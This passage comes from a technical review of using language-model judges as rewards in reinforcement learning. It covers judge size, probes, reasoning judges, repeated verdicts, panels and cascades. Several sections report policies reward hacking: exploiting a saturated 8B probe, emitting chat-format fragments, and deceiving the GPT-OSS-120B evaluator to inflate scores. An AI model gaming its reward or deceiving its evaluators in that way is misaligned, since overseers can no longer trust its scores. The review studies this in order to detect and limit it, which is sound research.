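| None (policy before training) | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
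| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdict | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

Training with any of the judges more than doubled the policy's score. With probes, the policy improved as the judge grew from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters but got worse at larger sizes, although the larger probes had been more accurate on fixed responses. The 8B probe produced the worst policy of all. The 8B model's written verdicts produced a better policy than its probe did, despite being far less accurate.

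Up to step 800, the 1.7B probe also used only 2.33 hours of judge time, compared with 24.98 hours for the 8B model's written verdicts. The training run was only 2 hours 20 minutes shorter with the probe (8 hours 52 minutes compared with 11 hours 12 minutes), because judge calls could run at the same time and the rest of each step took just as long with either judge. On average, each hour of judge time saved shortened the run by about 6 minutes.

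In one check on 50 responses, the probe took 0.08 seconds per criterion, while the larger model's written verdict took 1.28 seconds, about 16 times as long. That model has 4.7 times as many parameters, so size probably explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from writing the verdict and from how efficiently the software ran each judge. The timings cover only these two judges, so they can't separate the effects of size and method.

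### When every rollout gets nearly the same score

Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes trained worse policies because of reward saturation. At step 800, they looked at eight groups of four rollouts for each of three judges.

| Training judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
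| Qwen3-8B, probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdict | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The 8B probe gave almost every rollout full marks. The test on fixed responses could not reveal this, because macro-F1 depends only on whether each verdict is right. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.9999 both count as a yes in that test. In training, the reward is calculated from the probabilities themselves, so the gap between them affects the reward.

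Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why a reward must separate responses as well as rank them. They studied policy gradient methods, the family of training algorithms that includes GRPO, and proved a lower limit on how long training takes to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to:

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

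The variance here is measured over the responses that the policy is likely to write at the start of training. If it falls to a thousandth, the minimum time becomes ten times as long, however accurate the rewards are. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train the policy slowly if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

The theorem describes an update that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO does divide by it, so evenly squeezed scores alone would not slow it down, but they make it more sensitive to small scoring errors. Suppose four rollouts have true qualities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. One judge gives exactly these scores. Another ranks the rollouts in the same order but squeezes the scores to 0.9986, 0.9990, 0.9992 and 0.9996. Both judges then mistakenly add 0.001 to the worst rollout's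 score, perhaps because of a stray phrase.

| True quality | Wide scores | Advantage | Narrow scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.301 | −1.39 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.28 | 0.9990 | −1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.28 | 0.9992 | −0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 1.39 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

The mistake makes no visible difference with wide scores, but with narrow scores, training reinforces the worst rollout as strongly as the best and pushes the policy away from the second best. The narrow scores in this example have a standard deviation of 0.0003, close to the 0.0005 that Xie and colleagues measured for the 8B probe.

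Razin and colleagues also tested the effect of spread by treating an existing reward model as the true measure of quality and training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several substitutes for it. One substitute ranked every pair of responses correctly, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.111. Five others ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate substitute than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a substitute even raised true quality faster than training on the true measure, which had a variance of 0.256.

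These advantages were greatest early in training. With a less accurate substitute, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited the substitute's errors. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true quality after one pass better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the squeezed substitute, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow.

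The spread of a judge's scores also depends on the policy. A judge may separate one policy's responses well but give another's nearly identical scores, so no single judge is best for every policy. The judge's accuracy can also vary with the policy. *RubricRL* (2025), which trains image generators, found that OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with people on 94.8 per cent of judgements in a test but miscounted objects more often when the images were poor. Training with this judge raised a 3.8-billion-parameter policy's score for drawing the right number of objects from 0.456 to 0.613, while the score of a weaker policy with 0.5 billion parameters went from 0.250 to 0.247.

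### Did saturation cause the damage?

The rewards at step 800 show that the 8B probe had stopped distinguishing between rollouts by then, but not when this began. If the probe gave nearly equal scores from the start, saturation could explain why the policy learned less. But saturation may instead have resulted from reward hacking, with the policy learning to produce a kind of text that the probe overrates and rewards climbing towards 1 while quality stalled.

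Some evidence supports this second explanation. The 8B probe's average reward was 1.000, but GPT-4o gave the same policy only 0.506 on the test questions. One of the policy's responses repeated fragments of the chat format, and GPT-4o scored it 0. The 1.7B probe's rewards were also too high, averaging 0.911 against a test score of 0.643. The gap was smallest for the written verdicts, at 0.706 against 0.594. These comparisons are rough, because the rewards come from 32 training rollouts per judge and the test scores from other questions. The saturation figures leave out the 4B probe, so the explanation for its weaker policy is untested.

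It is also uncertain whether the 8B probe was more accurate when it supplied the rewards. Xie and colleagues trained the main probe for fixed responses with 18,032 labels, but the reward probe with only 3,766. The 1.7B model needed few labels, reaching a macro-F1 of 0.818 with 250 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000, but they did not run this test on the 8B model. The 8B model's hidden states have more dimensions, which makes it easier for a probe to overfit a small set of labels and return probabilities very near 0 or 1. This could have caused both poor accuracy on new responses and saturation.

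A developer could distinguish between these explanations by recording the spread of rewards within each group from the first step and having a reference judge score some of the same rollouts. If the rewards are close together but the reference judge's scores are not, the training judge is failing to separate responses that differ. If both sets of scores are close together, the rollouts may be equally good, in which case the model has little left to learn from the prompt.

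### How much to trust the small judge's win

Unlike the 8B model that gave written verdicts, the 1.7B probe was trained on labels from GPT-4o, which also scored the final policies. This gave the probe a clear advantage. If GPT-4o consistently overrates some kinds of answer, the probe would have trained the policy to write them, and GPT-4o would then have overrated them in the final test. But all four probes were trained on GPT-4o's labels, so this can't explain why the 8B probe's policy did so much worse than the 1.7B probe's.

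Two checks suggest that the policy really improved. One member of the research team compared 100 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written each, and preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe in 72 cases and the untrained policy in 6. Accuracy also rose from 33.5 to 38.8 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both checks compared the trained policy with the untrained one, so they don't show whether the small probe was a better judge than the 8B model.

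GPT-5 also judged a sample of fixed responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 85.3 per cent of criteria. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's labels were idiosyncratic, but GPT-5 didn't rescore the policies trained with the different judges. A fairer comparison would use a final judge that had supplied no training labels, or train the 8B text judge on the same labels as the probe.

The difference between the two policies, 0.643 and 0.594, is also small. With 100 test questions, it is about one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. The difference between the 1.7B and 8B probes, 0.643 and 0.506, is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Xie and colleagues ran each judge once, with one policy from the same family as all the judges, so neither calculation includes the randomness of training. Another run could change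 the order of the probes.

A 1.7-billion-parameter probe can probably train a policy about as well as an 8-billion-parameter text judge in this setting, using about a tenth of the judge time. The evidence doesn't show that 1.7 billion parameters is the best size. There is also little evidence about stronger judges, since the largest one tested had 8 billion parameters and often gave false credit in writing.

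### From 32 billion parameters to a frontier model

A second experiment used much larger judges. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B as the policy on 8,000 prompts with each of three judges: Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept the prompts, rubrics and training settings fixed. The table gives the results on two parts of ArenaHard, a test of difficult requests, and on PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal reasoning.

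| Training judge | ArenaHard, difficult prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policy trained with the 32B judge scored highest on two of the three tests and second on the other. The three judges' results were within 1.9 points of each other on every test, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, so their order means little. But the experiment gives no sign that a judge with seven times as many parameters, or a frontier model, trained a better policy than the 32B judge did.

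Sonnet 4.6 also judged the final tests, but any advantage this gave the policy it had trained was too small to put that policy ahead. One reason may be that Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer responses during training, and more of the policy's answers then hit the output length limit in the tests. Qwen3-235B left slightly fewer groups in which all rollouts passed or all failed, which gave GRPO more to learn from, but this didn't lead to clearly better results either.

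The two larger judges made opposite kinds of mistake. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, Qwen3-235B gave false credit 16 times and wrongly rejected a criterion once, while Sonnet 4.6 gave false credit once and wrongly rejected a criterion 18 times. The people checking could see the judges' labels and reasoning, which may have influenced them. Both judges were wrong on just under a fifth of the verdicts, and training with either one produced similar policies. That similarity would make sense if much of each judge's leniency or strictness applied equally to all rollouts for a prompt, because GRPO would then cancel it out.

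Filtering the training data also helped to keep rollouts' rewards different from one another. Zhang and colleagues kept only the prompts and rubrics on which the starting policy passed 20 to 50 per cent of the time. This removed prompts on which nearly all rollouts would have passed or nearly all would have failed. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, training without this filter lowered the ArenaHard score on difficult prompts by 6.8 points, far more than any change of judge did. Those scores came from an earlier evaluation with a different final judge, so the sizes of the two effects can be compared only roughly. A developer with saturated rewards may therefore gain more from choosing different prompts than from using a larger judge.

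### Small judges and weak judges

These results seem at first to conflict with Scale AI's experiments, in which a weak judge did harm, and with Li and colleagues' experiments, in which training with larger judges produced better policies.

Much of the conflict disappears if capability is separated from size. On fixed science responses, the 1.7B probe was a more capable judge than the 8B model giving written judgments, at least by GPT-4o's standard. This shows that a small model can judge well with the right method and some training, but it doesn't show that a policy can learn safely from a judge that makes many mistakes. The 30-billion-parameter judge that Li and colleagues used was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lenient model from Scale AI's comparison. Qwen3-32B has almost the same total size but uses all its parameters for every token, and it may be a much better judge.

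The wording of the criteria matters too. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs to require as little knowledge from the judge as possible, and a 32B judge may be good enough for such criteria but not for vaguer ones. In *RISED*, results got worse with the 8B judge, but Zhang and colleagues did not train policies with judges smaller than 32B, so their experiment can't show at what size results would get worse.

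Training length may also explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 steps, while the policy trained by the weak judge in Scale AI's medical runs began to decline only after step 200. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a step covers different amounts of data in the two experiments. But 60 steps may have been too few for the policy to find the 32B judge's weaknesses, and the three judges might not stay level in a much longer run.

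The 8B probe shows the same danger. It had the highest score on fixed responses of all the judges Xie and colleagues tried, yet by step 800 it was giving full marks to a policy that earned about half marks from GPT-4o. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Before choosing a judge, a developer should therefore test it on the policy's own responses, and repeat the test on responses from later in training.

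### What Amazon's researchers chose

Zhang and most of his co-authors work at Amazon, and *QUBRIC* also describes how they trained a shopping assistant. Qwen3-235B judged each criterion in a separate call. Some criteria, such as a price limit, were specific to a customer's request. Others, which they call global, applied to every response and covered faults such as recommending a product that doesn't exist.

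The criteria specific to each request made the assistant more helpful but also led to new faults. With these criteria alone, the rate of invented product identifiers was 29.5 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent after training only on rewards that a program could check. Adding five global criteria lowered the rate to 7.7 per cent. Adding another 13 lowered it to 5.5 per cent and cut wrong-category product recommendations from 2.0 to 0.5 per cent.

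The researchers nevertheless used only the five criteria in their main experiments, because each criterion needs a separate call to the judge for every rollout. With 8 prompts per step and 32 rollouts per prompt, the other 13 would have required 3,328 more verdicts per step, or about 1.3 million over the 400 steps of training. They had tested Qwen3-32B, which needs less compute, as a judge only for general instructions. If it had worked as well for shopping, they could have used the saved compute to check some or all of the 13 omitted criteria.

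## Longer reasoning, repeated judgements and panels

A developer with spare compute for judging can use a larger judge or have a smaller one do more work per verdict. The smaller judge can write out its reasoning before it answers. It can also judge the same response several times, so that the developer can average the verdicts. The developer can also have a panel of several different models judge each response and take the majority or median verdict.

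Longer reasoning, repeated judgements and panels address different errors. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces random errors but keeps any mistake that the judge makes every time. A panel can also outvote a mistake that only one member makes, but not one that most members share. Longer reasoning can correct a mistake that the judge would make every time if it answered immediately, though the reasoning may be wrong. Averaging k verdicts multiplies the judge's output tokens by k, a panel uses the combined compute of all its members, and the compute needed for reasoning depends on how many tokens the judge writes.

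### Reasoning before the verdict

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges, both with and without reasoning. The judges picked the better of two responses from RewardBench, a test with four categories, and saw every pair in both orders. The table gives their accuracy in per cent without and with reasoning. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) with reasoning as a multiple of the number without, averaged over the categories.

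| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 51.9 → 62.0 | 2.2× |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 67.6 → 77.9 | 1.8× |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 79.1 → 89.7 | 1.8× |

Reasoning raised the average score by 10 to 11 points for judges of every size. With reasoning, the 1.7B judge came within about a point of the 4B judge without it, and used about a quarter less computation for the same amount of input text. Even with reasoning, the smallest judge did worse than random guessing on difficult chat and safety.

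The FLOP counts understate how much reasoning would slow a training loop. A multiple of 1.8 means that the judge wrote roughly 0.8 tokens for each token it read, and writing a token takes far longer than reading one.

When the 4B judge gave its verdicts without reasoning, combining repeated verdicts tripled the FLOPs but raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points, so it must have repeated most of its mistakes. Reasoning also reduced some biases. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the 4B judge kept to its choice 91.3 per cent of the time with reasoning and 83.4 per cent without. When they padded the worse response with extra text, it kept to its choice 83.5 per cent of the time with reasoning and 73.9 per cent without.

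On safety, a written rubric helped more than reasoning. It raised the 4B judge's accuracy to 95.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for reasoning, and increased FLOPs by only about a quarter. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety depends on specific rules, which a rubric can spell out. They say the advantage held at every size, but the 0.6B judge's accuracy fell from 47.8 to 44.0 per cent with the rubric.

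### Averaging repeated verdicts

If a judge gives scores with a constant bias and independent random noise, averaging k of them has this effect:

expected squared error = bias² + noise variance / k

Averaging three verdicts removes two-thirds of the noise variance and averaging eight removes seven-eighths, so the first two extra verdicts provide about three-quarters of the reduction from all seven.

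Some developers lower the judge's temperature instead, which makes it choose the most probable next token more often. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.1 to reduce the variation in rewards, in a set-up where judge calls take up most of the training time. Lowering the temperature takes no extra compute, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, to benefit from repeated sampling. They started with Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. For each prompt, the judge writes its own principles, uses them to critique the responses, and scores each response from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, it earned a reward of 1 if it gave the best response the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

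Each new sample can start from different principles, so the samples may catch different faults. Adding the scores also gives a finer scale, since eight samples give totals from 8 to 80. A second 27-billion-parameter model, called a meta reward model, can rate the samples and discard the worse half before the remaining scores are added.

The table gives the judge's average score on four tests.

| Samples | All samples | Better half only |
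|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Going from 8 to 32 samples quadrupled the amount of text generated but added less than a point. Part of the gain from voting only recovers points lost by sampling at random. A single verdict scored 69.9 when the judge always chose the most probable next token, and voting over 32 random samples was only 1.1 points better. The researchers also built a more conventional judge from the same Gemma model, using whatever training data and settings were compatible with it. That judge gained 0.6 points from eight samples, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM-27B.

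Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained larger judges. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27B judge roughly matched one verdict from a judge with 671 billion parameters, and eight votes with the meta reward model did better. If the verdicts are equally long, the 32 votes take more compute than the single verdict. That would be true even if the larger judge used all its parameters for every token, and it uses only a fraction of them. The small judge does need less memory, and it can produce its samples in parallel.

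They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length about problems such as mathematics. On 300 examples, it did worse than their 236-billion-parameter judge. Long reasoning therefore doesn't make every model a better judge, and the kind of reasoning a model has learned matters.

The DeepSeek experiments tested judges on fixed responses and left their use in training to future work. A year later, Lail and Markham's *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested repeated sampling with newer judges that had no special training for it. Each judge scored four responses from 1 to 10 and had to give the best one the highest score. Costs are relative to single verdicts from GPT-5.4.

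| Judge | One verdict | Average of eight | Cost of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight verdicts cost only five times as much as one, because the provider charged for the input once. Eight verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini cost a fifth more than one from GPT-5.4 and together were 7.5 percentage points more accurate. About 70 per cent of the gain came from the first three verdicts, close to what the formula predicts. The best judge was Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 84.8 per cent accuracy with eight verdicts, and 85.8 per cent when its instructions included one sentence on what mattered for the type of question.

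These gains depend heavily on how ties are scored. Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. GPT-5.4 had ties in 20.4 per cent of cases with one verdict, but only 4.5 per cent when eight verdicts were averaged. If these were all ties for first place, it picked a wrong response outright in 7.9 per cent of cases with one verdict and 14.0 per cent with eight. Averaging broke most of the ties, and more often correctly than incorrectly. If half of the ties were instead counted as correct, to match the expected result of a coin toss, accuracy would rise only from 81.9 to 83.8 per cent.

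Breaking ties is still useful in training with GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward. A developer who runs the judge on their own server may not need repeated verdicts to break ties, since the judge's probabilities for each possible score already provide a finer reward in one pass.

Lail and Markham work for Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools. They switched the models' reasoning off, and they point out that reasoning alone might bring some of the same gains. Averaging also did not make a small judge's verdicts match a large one's. With eight verdicts each, GPT-5.4 mini picked the same winner as GPT-5.4 in 78.7 per cent of cases, and this figure had stopped rising.

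### Panels of different models

A panel can remove errors that repeated sampling of one judge can't, if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 10 per cent of verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, the same rate as for three independent runs of one such judge. If all three make the same mistake on 6 per cent of verdicts and their other errors are independent, the vote is wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time.

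Recent models share many of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of responses with human verdicts, including essays, conversations and chemistry answers. It also tested Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. On all seven sets where most criteria had several ordered levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with people.

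The researchers then checked how the three language models had answered on 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96 per cent) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors had been independent. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because on the sets with several human raters, 62 of 72 such errors involved criteria on which the raters had disagreed.

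In Rao and Callison-Burch's results, a jury that took the median of its judges' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than its best member. That member is a hard standard to beat because the researchers identified it from the results, while a developer has to choose a judge beforehand. A panel can therefore still protect against a bad choice, but it costs as much as running every member, and its verdict isn't ready until the slowest one finishes.

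More reasoning did not make the judges' mistakes more independent. High reasoning effort roughly doubled Gemini's cost and raised Luna's by about a quarter, but the language models repeated 97 per cent of Jev's confident errors. The more expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95 per cent. Jayarao and colleagues found large gains from reasoning, but they compared it with no reasoning and used much smaller models, so these results don't contradict theirs.

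Panels are more practical when they aren't used to compute the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models as their reference judge, but needed them only on 300 test prompts every 25 steps. Even then, panel members can make the same mistake and agree on a wrong verdict.

### Reasoning judges inside the training loop

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning helps a judge during training as well as on fixed responses. They used GPT-OSS-120B in place of human judgement, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used a large reward model. GPT-OSS-120B, set to its highest reasoning effort, scored responses from 0 to 9 for overall quality, producing about 164,000 training examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to give the same scores.

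The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning along with its scores. They then practised with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − GPT-OSS-120B's score)² / 81

A score that was three points off earned 0.89, and an answer without a valid score earned −1. This second stage mostly fixed the format, reducing the share of the judges' outputs with faults such as endless repetition from 5–10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

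Next, each judge supplied the reward for GRPO training of three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned each one. GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts at intervals during training.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended with nearly perfect scores from the judge used in training, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B first rose and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't help either.

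Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges received increasingly high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, with slow gains for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster gains after that. The 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to produce this improvement. Scores for policies trained with it fell as training went on, though less than with the 1.7B non-reasoning judge.

The policies trained by the reasoning judges scored well partly by deceiving GPT-OSS-120B and other judges, so their scores overstate the quality of their answers. The experiment is better evidence of how accurately each small judge transferred GPT-OSS-120B's preferences to the policy it trained than of which judge produced the most useful policy.

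### Why agreement on fixed responses was misleading

Before training the policies, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the judges on 738 fixed examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, multiplied here by 100 so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Alpha penalizes large differences in scores more than small ones. The table compares alpha with what happened to the policies.

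| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
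| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | severe reward hacking |

A developer who chose a judge by agreement would have picked the 14B non-reasoning judge over the 4B reasoning judge and got a worse result, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B. The judges marked "reinforcement learning only" also reasoned, but they were not trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Skipping that training lowered the 4B judge's agreement by less than a point, but the policies trained with that judge declined like those trained with non-reasoning judges. The original Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without reinforcement learning or training on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, improved the policies only slightly.

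The benefit therefore came from reasoning like the standard judge rather than from reasoning in general. A judge that has learned how GPT-OSS-120B reaches its verdicts may keep agreeing with it on unfamiliar responses, including those where GPT-OSS-120B is wrong. Measuring agreement again on responses from late in training would test this explanation. The explanation would also matter in practice, because many companies hide their models' reasoning, and developers can't train a small judge on reasoning they can't see.

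The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers had GPT-OSS-120B produce shorter reasoning and trained 8B judges to imitate it. The judges averaged 43 tokens per verdict at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. High effort used almost five times as many tokens as medium for a small gain of about 3 points in agreement on fixed responses, but only the policies trained with the high-effort judge reached the best scores.

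For the judges with rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a separate rubric for each prompt. The rubrics raised the original 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 after the model was trained on the standard's scores. They did not prevent reward hacking, though rubrics might still help in training. The judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. A separate verdict on each criterion might have been harder to exploit, but the researchers did not test that.

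### What the reasoning judge cost

The policy trained on four computers with eight A100 GPUs each, and the reasoning judge needed another four. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step, and used about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. Running the judge on separate hardware can let some of its work overlap with generation, but the developer still has to pay for the GPUs.

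Preparing the judge also took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, not including the compute for GPT-OSS-120B's labels. Training on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning took two or three passes through the data, at about 10 hours per pass on eight GPUs, and reinforcement learning took another 20 to 40 hours on 32 GPUs. A developer can train the judge once and use it for several policies, but the judge's reasoning takes compute in every run.

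A small reasoning judge may still need less arithmetic than a larger judge that answers immediately. A 4B judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 performs about 16 trillion operations, compared with 28 trillion for a 14B judge that reads the same text and writes a single token. But the 4B judge will usually take longer, because it writes 1,000 tokens instead of one. The choice depends on whether the developer is short of GPUs or of time.

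Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried 8B judges that compare two responses instead of scoring one. The reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 94.8 per cent of fixed pairs and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0 per cent, and training with them produced the same difference as before. Each rollout's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the others in its group. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so a judge that compares them all reads 56 responses instead of eight. On the same hardware, training took about six times as long as with a judge that scored responses separately, so the team did not run larger experiments.

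*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a way to compare rollouts with fewer judge calls. The method arranges 16 rollouts in a ring, and the judge compares each one only with its neighbours, which takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each rollout appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for either position cancels out. But each rollout takes part in only two comparisons, so if the reward is the share of comparisons won, one wrong verdict changes it by half its range.

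## Using a strong judge on only some responses

A developer can have a weaker, faster judge mark every response and a strong judge mark only a fraction of them. In a cascade, the strong judge decides the cases the weaker judge is unsure of, and its verdicts count towards the reward. In an audit, the strong judge re-marks a random sample to measure how often the weaker judge is wrong. A cascade can't replace an audit, because its strong judge never checks the cases where the weaker judge is confident but wrong.

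### What a cascade saves

Suppose a verdict costs 1 unit from the cheap judge and 20 from the strong one, and the cheap judge sends 15 per cent of cases to the strong judge. Suppose also that the cheap judge is right on 95 per cent of the cases it decides itself, and the strong judge is right on 98 per cent of the cases it receives.

mean cost = 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4

overall accuracy = 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 98% ≈ 95.5%

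The cascade costs a fifth as much as using the strong judge on every response. If the cheap judge would have been right on only 70 per cent of the cases it passed on, it would be 91.3 per cent accurate on its own, so the cascade removes almost half of the errors. About 93 per cent of the remaining errors are in cases the cheap judge kept, so even a perfect strong judge would raise overall accuracy to only 95.8 per cent.

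The saving in time is smaller, because a response that the weaker judge sends to the strong judge has to wait for both in turn. In GRPO, it also delays the rest of its group. If each response independently has a 15 per cent chance of being sent to the strong judge, 73 per cent of groups of eight will contain at least one that is.

### Setting the threshold in "Trust or Escalate"

A cascade needs a measure of the cheap judge's confidence and a threshold below which it passes a case on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method for choosing the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Its judges compare two responses and predict which one people would prefer. Mistral-7B judges first. If it is unsure, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5 is unsure. If GPT-4-turbo is unsure too, the cascade gives no verdict. All three models are far older than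 the best judges of late 2026.

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict, but this was usually too high. On one set of chatbot responses, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 0.217 (its expected calibration error).

Jung and colleagues therefore use a method they call simulated annotators. They show the judge a few choices made by one person and have it predict that person's choice on a new pair of responses. They repeat this with examples from other people, usually five people in all, and average the probabilities. If the judge gives response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.68.

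This lowered GPT-4-turbo's calibration error to 0.095. Replacing the people's choices in the examples with random ones raised the error only to 0.113, so most of the improvement came from averaging over varied prompts, not from imitating particular people.

To set the threshold, they use about 500 pairs with known human preferences. They start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true rate of disagreement. They stop at the last threshold before this bound exceeds the rate they will accept.

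For example, suppose the target is 90 per cent agreement, and the developer accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing it. At one threshold, the judge keeps 200 pairs and disagrees with people on 12, or 6 per cent. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 8.8 per cent, which is under 10 per cent, so the threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, the judge keeps 300 pairs and disagrees on 25, or 8.3 per cent, but the upper bound is about 10.8 per cent, so the threshold is too low. Jung and colleagues also tried setting thresholds from the observed rate alone, which met the target in only about half of the trials with GPT-4-turbo as the only judge.

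In a cascade, they repeat the procedure for each judge, using only the pairs that the earlier judges passed on, and divide the accepted chance of failure equally between the judges. The guarantee is then:

P(verdict agrees with people, given that the cascade gives a verdict) ≥ target

This holds with at least 90 per cent probability over the choice of labelled pairs, if new cases come from the same source as those pairs. It applies only to average agreement over the cases on which the cascade gives a verdict, so agreement on a particular kind of case may be much lower.

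The table shows results on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Coverage is the share of pairs that received a verdict, and cost is relative to judging every pair once with GPT-4-turbo.

| Method | Target agreement | Actual agreement | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every pair | none | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cascade, one simulated annotator | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
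| Cascade without GPT-4-turbo, one annotator | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |
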